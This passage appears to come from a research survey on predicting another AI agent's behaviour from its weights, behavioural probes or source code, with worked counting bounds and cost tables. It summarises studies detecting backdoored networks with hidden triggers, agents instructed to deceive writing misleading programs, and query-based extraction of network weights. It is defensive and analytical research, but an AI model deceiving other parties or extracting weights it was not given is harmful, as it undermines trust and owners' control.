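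Transformers also have more ways to differ in their weights while behaving identically. An attention head decides which earlier words matter for the current one, and its query and key weights affect the output only through their product. In the simplest case, with one number each, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 do the same as 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5. Reordering neurons gives a huge but finite number of equivalent networks, while changing query and key weights this way gives infinitely many. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lists these equivalences for a complete language model, including the order of the heads and the numbering of the vocabulary. It then turns the model into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights on the edges, and adds extra nodes and edges so that equivalent models give the same graph.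 A network that processes graphs can then read a transformer of any depth or width. On small language models, it predicted the mix of text in the training data with 25% less error (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) than earlier graph-based readers. It also halved their error in finding which weights fine-tuning had changed.

Reading only the changes made by fine-tuning is easier than reading the whole model. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which stores each update as the product of two thin matrices. Infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same product, so *W2T* (Han, Neri et al., 2026) converts every update to one standard form before reading it. From that form, it predicts what a fine-tuned model is for and how well it performs, without running the model. This helps only an assessor that also knows the base model, because the update alone gives little information.

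In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) have fine-tuned models describe their own changes. They produced 4,760 versions of a language model, each of which brings up a particular topic when a secret code appears in the prompt. Using 4,660 of these, they trained a single add-on (itself a LoRA update) that makes any such version name its topic when asked what it learned. On the 100 held-out versions, the answers averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale, whereas asking 20 ordinary questions without the code revealed almost nothing. The add-on also worked with a kind of secret code not used in training. However, an add-on trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. An assessor would therefore have to train an add-on with examples of what it wants to know, such as whether a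 model defects.

#### Language models as readers

A language model can also be the evaluator. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to read transformers of about 2,000 parameters, giving it each row of weights as if it were a word. Its first task was to predict a small network's output from the network's weights. It learned to multiply a row of weights by an input, but its accuracy stayed at 45% when it had to compute a whole block at once. A predictor that ignored the block's weights would have scored 45.1%, so the language model had learned a shortcut that did not use them. Kabra and colleagues then had the language model do the five multiplications one at a time and used ordinary code for the steps between them. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

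An assessor could get the same answers with far less computation by running the small network itself. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the difficulty lies in chaining many steps together, not in extracting information from the weights. Kabra and colleagues then trained the language model to spot simple faults, such as neurons that never respond, and tested it on networks with hidden triggers, which were absent from its training. It caught 94% of the networks with the standard kind of trigger but also flagged 20% of the clean ones, and it did worse on a broader mix that included networks built to look ordinary. Feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

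The newest general-purpose models can read some policies with no special training. Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given only the weights as text, correctly named the simplified Atari game each of four policies had learned. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using new networks, more attempts and grading rules fixed in advance. The four Atari policies had 13,586 weights each, or about 36,500 tokens of text. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 8 when Kundu reordered the hidden neurons. It also recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained.

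Claude relied partly on the weights and partly on what it already knew about the games. The policies took the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, and Claude correctly found the few bytes with unusually large weights. It then recalled which game stores the position of the ball or a paddle in those bytes. In Ms. Pac-Man it also found the important bytes, but it recalled no memory layout that matched them and got the game wrong all five times. When Kundu padded the inputs and outputs of simple control policies so that their shape would not reveal the task, Claude named whichever well-known benchmark had the padded shape in 47 of 56 runs. In one version of that test, its stated confidence was about 0.82 for both right and wrong answers, so an assessor could not have used it to decide when to trust the reading.

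Claude did better on questions about a model's structure than on questions about its training language. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three language models with about 7.1 million weights each, and a programming environment where it could calculate with the weights but not run the models. In all 15 runs, Claude's list of heads that copy repeated text included the one Kundu had measured doing so. Asked which language each model had trained on, Claude answered "English" every time, which was right for one of the three. Whether an opponent retaliates after a defection is closer to a question about structure. But Kundu's reading tests did not include a policy for a social dilemma, so it is unknown whether the skill carries over.

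### Asking for source code instead of weights

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that weights are the wrong thing to exchange, because modern policies are so large and because many sets of weights can describe the same behavior. They saw no workable solution to the second problem, but the order-ignoring designs and Kundu's results show that this was too pessimistic, at least for small networks. The objection about size still stands. At the 2.6 tokens per weight that Kundu measured, a policy with a million weights would take about 2.6 million tokens, while a program that copies its opponent's last move takes a few lines.

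Lin and colleagues therefore have agents write their policies as programs and use a language model to read them. The language model receives the rules of the game and the opponent's program, and writes a program to play against it. The system tests this program and returns the error message if it crashes, or the moves and rewards from several games if it runs. An automatic procedure uses this feedback to improve the prompt, and the language model tries again. After a set number of attempts, the other agent does the same against the new program. At the end, the method keeps the pair of programs that earned the highest total reward. The language model reads the opponent's program while writing, but the finished programs, unlike Tennenholtz's copy-only program, do not read each other when they play.

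With OpenAI's o4-mini as the language model, the agents quickly found the best outcome in three coordination games where both players receive the same payoff. They did less well in a foraging task where two agents must reach food on a grid and collect it together. Some programs came close to the best possible score, but the average varied widely between revisions and declined in the later stages, and some programs failed to run. None of these tasks gives an agent a reason to mislead the other, so they test whether a language model can understand and respond to a program, but not what happens when the players' interests conflict.

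In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84% of the time, so it was mostly following the code's logic rather than its names and comments. The models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. The test doesn't cover how a program responds to a partner that defects, which an assessor also needs to know.

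They then had language models write programs and revise them over ten rounds, with each program able to read the other's code as it played. The programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The models mostly responded to what the opponent had done by rewriting their programs between rounds, rather than by having the programs inspect the opponent during the game. A one-shot game doesn't allow such revision, so the first-round programs are probably the better guide to how models would play one.

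Policies in code can also be stronger than neural ones, at least in simple games. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a language model write programs for 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with its opponents' code in the prompt. They scored each method by its average result against 43 hand-written programs plus its worst result against any of them. Their best method scored 122, while neural networks trained by reinforcement learning scored −532. A large language model that predicted the opponent's next move, with no program to inspect, scored 126. With many opponents, the code no longer fits in the prompt, so Hennes and colleagues included only the five most important programs or replaced the code with summaries. The method that scored 122 scored 68 with summaries, which suggests that details of the code mattered.

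Requiring code also has drawbacks. Most trained policies are networks with no readable program behind them, so an assessor that insists on code cannot judge them. A program may also hand its decision to a neural network, in which case the code shows the call but not how the network decides. The unstable foraging results suggest that the problem is worst for skills that are hard to write down. Code can also mislead its readers. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, agents told to deceive when it was to their advantage sometimes wrote programs whose main purpose seemed to be to give the other side a false impression, though they earned little more than their opponents by doing so. In all of these experiments, the researchers ran the programs themselves, so each agent could trust that its opponent was running the code it had read.

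## How much each method can reveal

An opponent's weights determine its output on every input, so a fingerprint adds no information to them, although it may be much easier to use. A finite fingerprint does not determine the opponent's answers on inputs it doesn't cover. If an opponent's network gives cooperation a 70% probability, an assessor can learn that probability from the weights or from a probe, but neither method can predict whether a particular random draw will produce cooperation.

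### Same behavior, different weights

Herrmann and colleagues point out that a prober cannot tell apart two networks that compute the same function, even if they use different algorithms. An assessor that only wants to predict the opponent's next action does not need to tell them apart, since the weights affect the action only through the function. The difference between the networks matters when the weights will change between the assessment and the game.

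*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, and finds that networks with identical input-output behavior can differ in their sensitivity to noise. With single numbers in place of matrices, one opponent might have weights 1 and 1 and another might have weights 10 and 0.1, so both return their input unchanged. If an error adds 0.1 to every weight, the first opponent multiplies its input by 1.21 and the second by 2.02.

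Further training can also distinguish the two opponents. A small gradient step changes the product of two weights by an amount proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum is 2 for the first opponent and 100.01 for the second, so the same training example changes the second opponent's behavior about 50 times as much.

Two networks that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same policy can still learn differently. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied LOLA, a learning rule under which an agent adjusts its policy while accounting for how the other agent will adjust in return. They gave two networks the same architecture and policy but different weights. After one LOLA update, the networks had very different probabilities of cooperating.

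The weights can also affect which policy an agent learns. Zhao and colleagues took a policy of five numbers and re-encoded it so that one parameter raised cooperation in the state where the agent had cooperated and the other had defected, and lowered it in the other four states. The agent could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

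The opponent's learning rule therefore affects how much an assessor loses by not seeing the weights. Zhao and colleagues designed a rule that penalizes changes in the policy instead of changes in the weights. They proved that two networks with the same policy still share a policy after an update under this rule, as long as there is a single best update. Computing the exact update is usually impractical, but with an approximation the two networks stayed much more alike than under LOLA.

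Training two networks on the same data does not necessarily erase their earlier differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) paired networks with different training histories and trained both on the same data. In most of the 20 pairs, the networks came to behave alike but kept different internal states, and a longer run of 50,000 shared updates did not remove the difference. The difference may matter little in practice, though, because simple classifiers fitted to the two sets of internal states performed about equally well given plenty of data.

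### How many opponents a set of probes can separate

If each probe has two possible answers, K probes can produce at most 2^K different fingerprints. With more than 2^K opponents, at least two must share a fingerprint, so the assessor cannot tell them apart even if all the opponents behave differently. Choosing each probe based on earlier answers does not raise this limit, because each answer still splits the remaining candidates into at most two groups. Separating N opponents therefore takes at least log₂ N probes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions, in which 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one object among about a million.

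A probe with more possible answers can distinguish more opponents. If a probe returns the probability of cooperation to three decimal places, it has 1,001 possible answers and can give almost as much information as ten yes-or-no answers. If it returns only a randomly drawn move, it has two possible answers and is also noisy. An assessor would have to repeat the same probe about 100 times to estimate a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.05.

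The bound is exact for opponents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that never randomize and look only at the last round. Each of the five numbers in such an opponent's policy is either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible strategies. Five probes, one for each number, distinguish all of them.

These five answers are also enough for choosing a strategy. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) describes a 2012 result by Press and Dyson about infinitely repeated games. Against an opponent that remembers only the last round, for any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that remembers one round gets exactly the same score.

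All of this assumes that the opponent looks only at the last round. Tit-for-two-tats looks at the last two, and defects only if the other player defected in both. It cooperates given an empty history or any history of one round, so its five answers match those of an opponent that always cooperates. An assessor that relied on those answers would expect to defect forever without punishment.

Longer memories quickly make a complete check impractical. Two rounds have 16 possible outcomes, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 deterministic strategies, not counting opening moves (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*). Twenty rounds have 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion. An assessor running a tiny network a million times per second would need almost 13 days to try them all, and more than 36,000 years for 30 rounds.

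The assessor needs far fewer probes if it knows that the opponent ignores part of the history. Glynatsi and colleagues study strategies that respond only to the other player's moves, and a subset that responds only to how many times the other player cooperated. The table shows how many probes reveal the whole strategy in each case, again excluding the opening moves.

| What the opponent responds to | Last round | Last 2 rounds | Last 20 rounds |
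|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' moves | 4 | 16 | About 1.1 trillion |
| The assessor's moves only | 2 | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| How often the assessor cooperated | 2 | 3 | 21 |

Reading an opponent's weights can show that its action never depends on its own past moves, which a sample of its answers cannot prove. If the network multiplies every input that records those moves by zero, they cannot affect its action. An assessor that can only query the network would have to try every history to be certain of this.

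A small network also cannot implement most of the strategies that 20 rounds of history allow. If each of the 1,218 weights in one of Crayton's policies takes up 32 bits, there are at most 2³⁸⁹⁷⁶ such networks. The minimum number of yes-or-no probes needed to identify the opponent's policy, according to the counting bound, therefore falls from 1.1 trillion to about 39,000. The bound does not guarantee that a set of probes that small would be enough.

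### Identifying an opponent from a known list

Herrmann and colleagues studied how many probes it takes to identify a function. In their model, an interrogator has a list of n functions that all return an answer on every input, and no two of them behave the same. The interrogator queries one of these functions and must work out which one it is.

The first result is that n − 1 queries are always enough to identify a function from a list of n, even if the interrogator fixes them in advance. Any two functions on the list differ on some input, which the interrogator can find by trying inputs in order. That input splits the list into two smaller groups, and the interrogator splits each group in the same way until every group contains one function. This takes n − 1 splits, so querying the inputs used for them identifies the function.

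Suppose an assessor knows that its opponent plays one of four strategies, including suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies the assessor's last move.

| Candidate | Opening move | After the assessor cooperates | After the assessor defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
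| Suspicious tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

An assessor that fixes its questions in advance needs all three to identify the strategy, because any two would leave two candidates indistinguishable. An interactive assessor needs only two. It asks for the opening move, then asks what happens after a defection if the answer was "cooperate", or after cooperation if the answer was "defect". Two is the minimum the counting bound allows for four candidates.

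Some lists are much harder, and Herrmann and colleagues prove that for these even an interactive interrogator may need all n − 1 queries. In their example, each function returns zero on one input of its own and returns every other input unchanged. The equivalent in a game is a list of opponents that each defect after one history of their own and cooperate after every other. Each time the assessor sees cooperation, it rules out only the candidate that would have defected after that history. With one candidate for each 20-round history, the counting bound is only 40 probes, but the assessor needs about 1.1 trillion in the worst case.

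Interactive probing can also need exponentially fewer queries than fixed probing. Suppose each candidate has a secret list of k moves, which it plays in order as long as the assessor has copied every move so far. If the assessor fails to copy one, the candidate defects from then on. An interactive assessor asks for the opening move, adds it to the history, asks again, and learns the whole list in k queries. With fixed probes, the assessor can distinguish two candidates whose lists differ only in the last move only by including a history that copies the k − 1 moves they share. There are 2^(k−1) such histories, and the assessor has to include them all, so lists of 20 moves require 20 interactive queries or at least 524,288 fixed ones.

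The proof by Herrmann and colleagues uses languages like the ones in their experiment. With four letters and six possible values for each of the three length differences, interactive probing takes at most 18 queries and fixed probing takes at least 180.

#### What the model assumes

These results depend on the interrogator having the complete list of candidates. Without it, the interrogator cannot work out which inputs separate them, and its conclusion may be wrong even after it has asked every question. An opponent that copies the assessor for 50 rounds and then defects forever would give the same three answers as tit-for-tat in the table above, so the assessor would identify it as tit-for-tat. Any finite set of probes that leaves out some input has this problem, because another policy can give the same answers and behave differently on that input. This is the basis for undetectable deviations,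 which are changes in a player's behavior that leave the other player's signal unchanged. In their model of partial information, Duclaux and colleagues also assume that both players know a finite set of possible programs.

An assessor without a list of candidates may be able to generate one from a limit on the opponent's complexity. Suppose it knows that the opponent is a state machine with at most s states that responds only to the assessor's moves. Each state has one of two actions and leads to one of s states after each of the assessor's two moves, which gives at most (2s²)^s machines. For three states, that is 5,832 machines. For ten states it is about 10²³, which is too many to list, although 77 yes-or-no probes would satisfy the counting bound. An assessor that holds the weights can read off the size of the network, but one that can only send queries has to trust someone else's description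 or infer the size from the answers.

The model also assumes that the interrogator can ask about any input at any time without consequences, which is true for an assessor with a private copy of the opponent. In live play, each question is a move that the opponent may remember. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, called strategies that never forgive a wrong move "vengeful" and introduced a grace period to deal with them. Against the opponents with secret lists, an assessor in live play would have only one chance to copy each move.

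However, an assessor needs less than the model requires. It needs only the opponent's answer to the one input the opponent will face in the game. If the assessor can reproduce that input exactly, a single query is enough even with a trillion candidates. Assessment is harder when the assessor does not know in advance which history or signal the opponent will see.

### Recovering the whole network from its answers

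An assessor can learn more from a neural network's outputs by measuring how they change as the input changes. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that queries alone are often enough to recover the network. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron switches on or off along a boundary in input space. These boundaries divide the space into regions, and the network computes a single linear function inside each region.

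The theorem applies to fully connected ReLU networks that meet two conditions:

- Neighboring regions always have different linear functions.
- The boundaries of any two connected neurons cross somewhere.

For almost all such networks (all except a set of measure zero), queries can recover the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and all the weights and biases. The recovery is exact except that the neurons may be in a different order, and each neuron's incoming weights may be multiplied by some positive number and its outgoing weights divided by the same number. Neither change affects the network's behavior, but rescaling does affect how it learns, as in the earlier example of the opponents with weights 1 and 1 and weights 10 and 0.1. A recovered copy therefore predicts what the opponent will do now, but not necessarily what it will do after more training.

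Rolnick and Körding's method cannot exactly recover the weight between two neurons that are never on at the same time, because small changes to that weight don't affect the output, so no query can detect them. This doesn't matter to an assessor that only wants to predict actions. More seriously, Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method, so an opponent's owner can block it. The method also requires piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and they tested it only on small networks.

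Carlini and others (2020) extended recovery to ReLU networks of any depth, but their attack and almost all of its successors assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption and recovered a range of deep networks in practice. Its attack guesses each layer's width and checks whether the recovery shows signs of a wrong guess. It also requires fully connected ReLU networks and access to the raw numerical outputs, as the earlier attacks did.

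If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can recover every network from queries. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks above a certain constant depth, even when the learner can query any input and needs only an approximate copy. Efficient algorithms exist for networks with one hidden layer. The proof uses the fact that the deeper networks can compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. An assessor could query such an opponent many times and still be unable to predict its next answer, but an assessor with the weights, which contain the key, could run the network itself. This result is compatible with Rolnick and Körding's theorem, which does not guarantee fast recovery for every network that meets its conditions.

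In games, assessors may get much less than these methods need, since an opponent may reveal only its chosen move (a label) and not its probabilities. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that recovering weights from labels alone is not always efficient, although an earlier 2025 result had shown that it could be. A single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, because the attacker learns that neuron's weights by seeing it switch off, which becomes exponentially harder to observe as the network gets deeper. They propose recovering such neurons by working across layers instead.

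The inputs may be restricted as well. Recovery methods change an input in tiny steps to find the exact points where neurons switch, but a policy for a repeated game takes a record of moves, each either cooperation or defection. If the opponent accepts only valid histories, the assessor can't take those steps. An assessor with a private copy could feed it any numbers, but would already have the weights.

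## Accuracy and cost in direct comparisons

Evaluators that learn from limited examples can lose accuracy by reading an opponent's weights instead of its answers, though an ideal evaluator would not. In most direct comparisons, evaluators that used probes did better. A 2025 experiment found the opposite, and the reason is still uncertain. None of these experiments involved a game against another player, so they indicate how well each method extracts information from a network, but not how well it predicts cooperation.

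### Control policies

The Cart Pole experiment by Harb and colleagues is the simplest comparison. Each evaluator had one hidden layer of 80 units and was used to improve the same five starting policies. A linear Cart Pole policy has only about 10 weights, fewer than the 40 numbers in its fingerprint. Both methods raised the return to about 70 out of 100, as expected from the equivalence argument for linear policies.

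A policy with one hidden layer of 30 units has 212 weights, but its fingerprint from 20 probes still has 40 numbers. All five starting policies reached near-optimal returns when the method used these fingerprints, but it failed when it used flattened weights. This test measures whether an evaluator leads to better policies, not whether its estimates are accurate, so it is only indirect evidence for assessing opponents.

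Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States*, compared the methods on policies with two hidden layers of 64 units. In Swimmer, such a policy has 4,866 weights, while its fingerprint, the output from 200 probes, has 400 numbers. The fingerprint evaluator did better in Swimmer, even though it used the same settings for every task and the raw-weight evaluator's settings were tuned separately for each one.

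In Hopper, much of the improvement came from sampling recent policies more often during training. The raw-weight evaluator was trained without this change, so the Hopper result does not separate the effect of the probes from that of the sampling. Faccio and colleagues did not run the comparison on their main policies, which have about 70,000 weights, because they considered using flattened weights infeasible at that size.

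### Recurrent networks and image networks

Herrmann and colleagues compared six evaluators on the recurrent networks described earlier. They gave each evaluator between 1.2 million and 2 million parameters so that size differences would not decide the result. The table shows the average loss over 15 training runs when an imitator worked from each evaluator's summary of a network, with lower values being better.

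| Evaluator | Language networks | Rotated-digit networks |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Transformer over neurons | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| Fixed probes | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Interactive probes | 0.015 | 0.017 |

On the language networks, the four evaluators that read weights had almost the same loss, although layer statistics discard most of the information in the weights and DWSNet keeps all that matters. This suggests that none of them identified which language a network had learned. DWSNet ignores neuron order by design and did no better than flattened weights, so neuron order cannot be the only difficulty. Herrmann and colleagues had partly compensated for neuron order in the flattened and transformer evaluators by shuffling the neurons in their training examples.

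The transformer's summaries of the digit networks contained so little information that the imitator ignored the network it was supposed to imitate and learned to recognize digits at any rotation. It then classified digits accurately even when the original network classified them badly. An evaluator in a game could fail in the same way by predicting what a typical opponent does and ignoring the one it faces. Its average accuracy could still look good if most opponents were typical.

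Evaluators that read weights did better on other questions. Herrmann and colleagues also trained predictors of each network's task, accuracy, training progress, and generalization gap (how much worse it does on new data than on its training data). Probing was best at identifying the task. For the digit networks, DWSNet was the most consistent on the other three properties, perhaps because training leaves traces in the weights that are hard to see in a few outputs. These three properties describe a network's training and competence, but an assessor mainly needs to predict how an opponent will act, which is closer to identifying the task.

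*Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* compares probing with two weight readers on four tests. One reader uses layer statistics, and the other is a graph network, which ignores neuron order. In two tests, the evaluator identifies the digit or type of clothing in a picture stored by a small network. In the other two, it ranks small image classifiers by how well they do on new images. The score for these rankings is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 when it is random.

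| Evaluator | Digit pictures | Clothing pictures | Classifiers, set 1 | Classifiers, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph network | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph network with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 directly learned probes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| 128 probes from a shared generator | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

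Probes from the shared generator scored highest on all four tests. Combining probes with weights did not reliably help. On clothing pictures, the graph network with 128 probes did worse than 128 directly learned probes alone, although it also had access to the weights. The number of probes also mattered. With 64 directly learned probes, accuracy on digit pictures was 87.3%, below the 92.3% that the graph network achieved from weights alone.

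The classifier tests may suit probing especially well. A poor classifier tends to spread its probabilities more evenly over the possible answers, and a predictor given only this uncertainty reached a correlation of 0.877 on the second set, higher than the graph network achieved without probes. An opponent's intention to defect may be less apparent from its answers to other questions.

### The contrary result from 2025

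Bohlinger and Peters found that raw weights worked better than 200 learned probes. In each round, they ran 4,096 noisy copies of one policy in the simulated Ant and trained the evaluator only on that round's results. They clipped the policy's weights because unrestricted growth had caused trouble at this scale. Raw weights alone also worked better than weights combined with probe answers, and better than features from a network designed to respect neuron order.

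Bai and colleagues built an evaluator that uses 512 learned probes, but they did not test a version that read raw weights, so their work does not show which method is better. They cite a 2022 study by Tang and colleagues in which using raw weights sometimes made an evaluator worse when the policy was large.

Bai and colleagues also suggest a reason to distrust older negative results. Griesbach's 2023 benchmark, in which earlier evaluators were uncompetitive, predates training methods that have considerably improved the standard algorithms, such as updating the evaluator many more times per policy update and training groups of evaluators together. Some differences between studies may therefore come from how researchers trained their evaluators rather than from what the evaluators received as input.

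### Possible explanations

**Amount of data.** An evaluator that reads weights has more parameters to learn than one that probes behavior, so additional examples should help it more. Bohlinger and Peters collected 4,096 returns in every round, while Faccio and colleagues used about 3,000 episodes in total (3 million time steps) in a Swimmer run. However, weight readers lost in other experiments with plenty of examples. Herrmann and colleagues had 9,000 snapshots of networks, and the picture tests had one network for each image in a large dataset. Those experiments used other tasks and evaluators, so the effect of data remains a conjecture. Testing it would require training both kinds of evaluator on populations of increasing size, with everything else constant.

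Policy size explains the difference between linear and multi-layer policies in Cart Pole, but there is no clear size at which flattened weights stop working. They failed on Cart Pole policies with 212 weights, yet the 2020 experiments with parameter-based value functions had some success in simple environments on policies with more than 4,000. The disadvantage of raw weights probably grows with policy size when the number of examples stays the same, but size alone does not predict which method works better.

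**A shared starting network.** In the Cart Pole experiment, every training policy had its own random weights, so a given position in the list of weights meant something different in each policy. The recurrent networks also started from separate random weights. In the Ant experiment, all 4,096 policies were noisy copies of one network, so each position had the same meaning in every copy. When the noise is small, the return is also nearly linear in it:

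J(θ + ε) ≈ J(θ) + g · ε

Here θ is the shared set of weights, ε is the noise added to one copy, and each entry of g is the effect on the return of a small change in one weight. An evaluator that reads the weights needs to learn only g, which is much easier than learning how any possible network will behave.

This explanation of the Ant result has the most support, but it too is a conjecture, and the direct evidence for it comes from a different task. In the classifier experiment by Horwitz and colleagues, a linear weight reader succeeded on networks with a common origin but did no better than guessing on unrelated ones. However, the Swimmer policies were also noisy copies of a single changing policy, and probes still did better there. A shared starting network probably makes weights easier to read, but it doesn't guarantee that weight reading is the better method.

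The probes in the Ant experiment may also have been weak, since directly learned probes can overfit. The result doesn't show whether better probes would have closed the gap. Clipping may have helped the weight reader too, by keeping the weights within the range it was trained on.

Opponents from unrelated developers resemble the separately initialized networks, on which probes have done better. Opponents fine-tuned from the same model are more like the noisy copies in the Ant experiment.

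### The cost of one assessment

Consider an opponent with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 6 outputs, which is the size of the policies that Faccio and colleagues used for Walker. Its weights and biases number

(17 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 6 + 6) = 71,942.

Suppose the evaluator's first layer has 256 units. If it reads the weights, that layer needs about 18.4 million learned weights, one per unit for each of the 71,942 inputs. If it uses 200 probes, it receives 200 × 6 = 1,200 outputs and needs 307,200 first-layer weights, plus 200 × 17 = 3,400 learned numbers for the probes.

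| | Reading the weights | 200 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the evaluator receives | 71,942 | 1,200 |
| Numbers to learn, through the first layer | 18.4 million | 0.31 million |
| Multiplications to run the opponent | None | 14.3 million |
| Multiplications in the evaluator's first layer | 18.4 million | 0.3 million |

The two methods need similar amounts of computation, but reading weights requires about 59 times as many learned parameters. An evaluator trained on 10,000 returns has about 1,800 parameters per return when it reads weights and about 31 when it uses probes. The higher ratio makes weight reading more dependent on training choices that limit overfitting. It does not necessarily mean the method will fail, since large networks often generalize well despite having more parameters than examples.

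The two methods take similar amounts of computation because the number of probes (200) is close to the number of first-layer units that read the weights (256). Running the opponent on one probe takes about one multiplication per weight, and so does calculating the input to one of those units. Probing therefore takes less computation when there are fewer probes than first-layer units. With 50 probes, the minimum that worked well in Walker, the total would fall to about 3.6 million multiplications.

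Evaluators that ignore neuron order avoid the huge first layer by reusing the same parameters for many weights, but they need more computation. For a batch of 64 digit-picture networks, the graph network with 128 probes needed 63.4 billion operations, while the generated probes needed 0.02 billion. For the classifiers, the figures were 94.6 billion and 3.4 billion.

Learning the probes takes more storage during training, because the assessor has to keep the weights of every training network. An assessor with fixed random probes can run each network once, store the answers and discard the weights. For 10,000 opponents of the size above, at four bytes per number, the weights take up about 2.9 gigabytes and the answers 48 megabytes.

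### The cost of example opponents

Both methods need a population of networks whose behavior the assessor has already measured, and producing this population can take far more computation than the assessments. In the Swimmer experiment by Harb and colleagues, 2,000 policies ran for 500 episodes each, a million episodes in total. A policy of the size above needs about 71 million multiplications for a 1,000-step episode, roughly as many as five assessments require, not counting the simulator.

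The measurements can be less precise. Faccio and colleagues ran each noisy policy for a single episode and reached a higher return in Swimmer with about 3,000 episodes. But most of their examples were relevant because their method generated new policies around the one it was currently improving. An assessor that doesn't know where its opponent came from can't concentrate its examples this way.

Generating networks with random weights takes little compute but becomes less useful as the networks grow. In Cart Pole, some random linear policies were nearly optimal, while the best random policies with a hidden layer performed much worse. An assessor that expects competent opponents must therefore train its example networks or obtain trained ones. Herrmann and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for 20,000 steps each and saved each one nine times, including once before training. Saving these versions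 adds weak and half-trained examples with almost no extra compute, but nine versions of one network are less varied than nine separately trained networks.

Bai and colleagues reuse experience to reduce the amount of play needed to evaluate policies. Their system trains ten policies at once and stores individual steps of play, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For any of the ten policies, the evaluator can compute a training target from a stored step and what that policy would do in the next state. One step can therefore help the evaluator learn about all ten without a separate episode for each. An assessor could do this for games with many moves, but a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no later state to evaluate.

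### What the opponent gives away

An assessment also puts the opponent at a disadvantage, because it gives the assessor information. If the opponent's owner hands over the weights, the assessor can run the network as often as it likes, use it in other games, fine-tune it or train a strategy to exploit it. The owner can't take the weights back. It can retrain the network to make the old copy less useful, but this also makes the assessment less useful.

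Weights can also reveal information about other networks. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* cites a 2024 method by Horwitz and colleagues that recovers a pre-trained model from the weights of several models fine-tuned from it. An owner who shares several fine-tuned agents could therefore expose their private base model.

Answers to probes reveal less than weights do, and the owner can limit them. At 32 bits per number, the example policy's weights contain about 2.3 million bits, while its 1,200 probe outputs contain 38,400. If the opponent has only two moves and reveals only the one it chooses, 200 probes yield at most 200 bits. The owner can count the queries, refuse some or round the outputs, though refusing and rounding make the assessment less informative.

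A few answers can still reveal something valuable. Faccio and colleagues trained a near-optimal copy of a Swimmer policy from three states, using only six numbers from the original. An answer's value depends on how much the assessor already knows about the task and which states it asks about. Query access can also expose some weights. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* cites work by Carlini and colleagues that recovers the exact weights of one layer of a network using only queries.

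In the Prisoner's Dilemma, disclosure can lower the payoff of an opponent that cooperates with everyone from 2 to −1, since a selfish assessor that learns this will defect. An opponent that cooperates only with cooperators may benefit from being understood.

When an assessor probes a network that the opponent's owner runs, the owner sees every question and can infer which situations the assessor cares about. An assessor with a private copy of the weights can read or probe it without revealing this.

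### Language models

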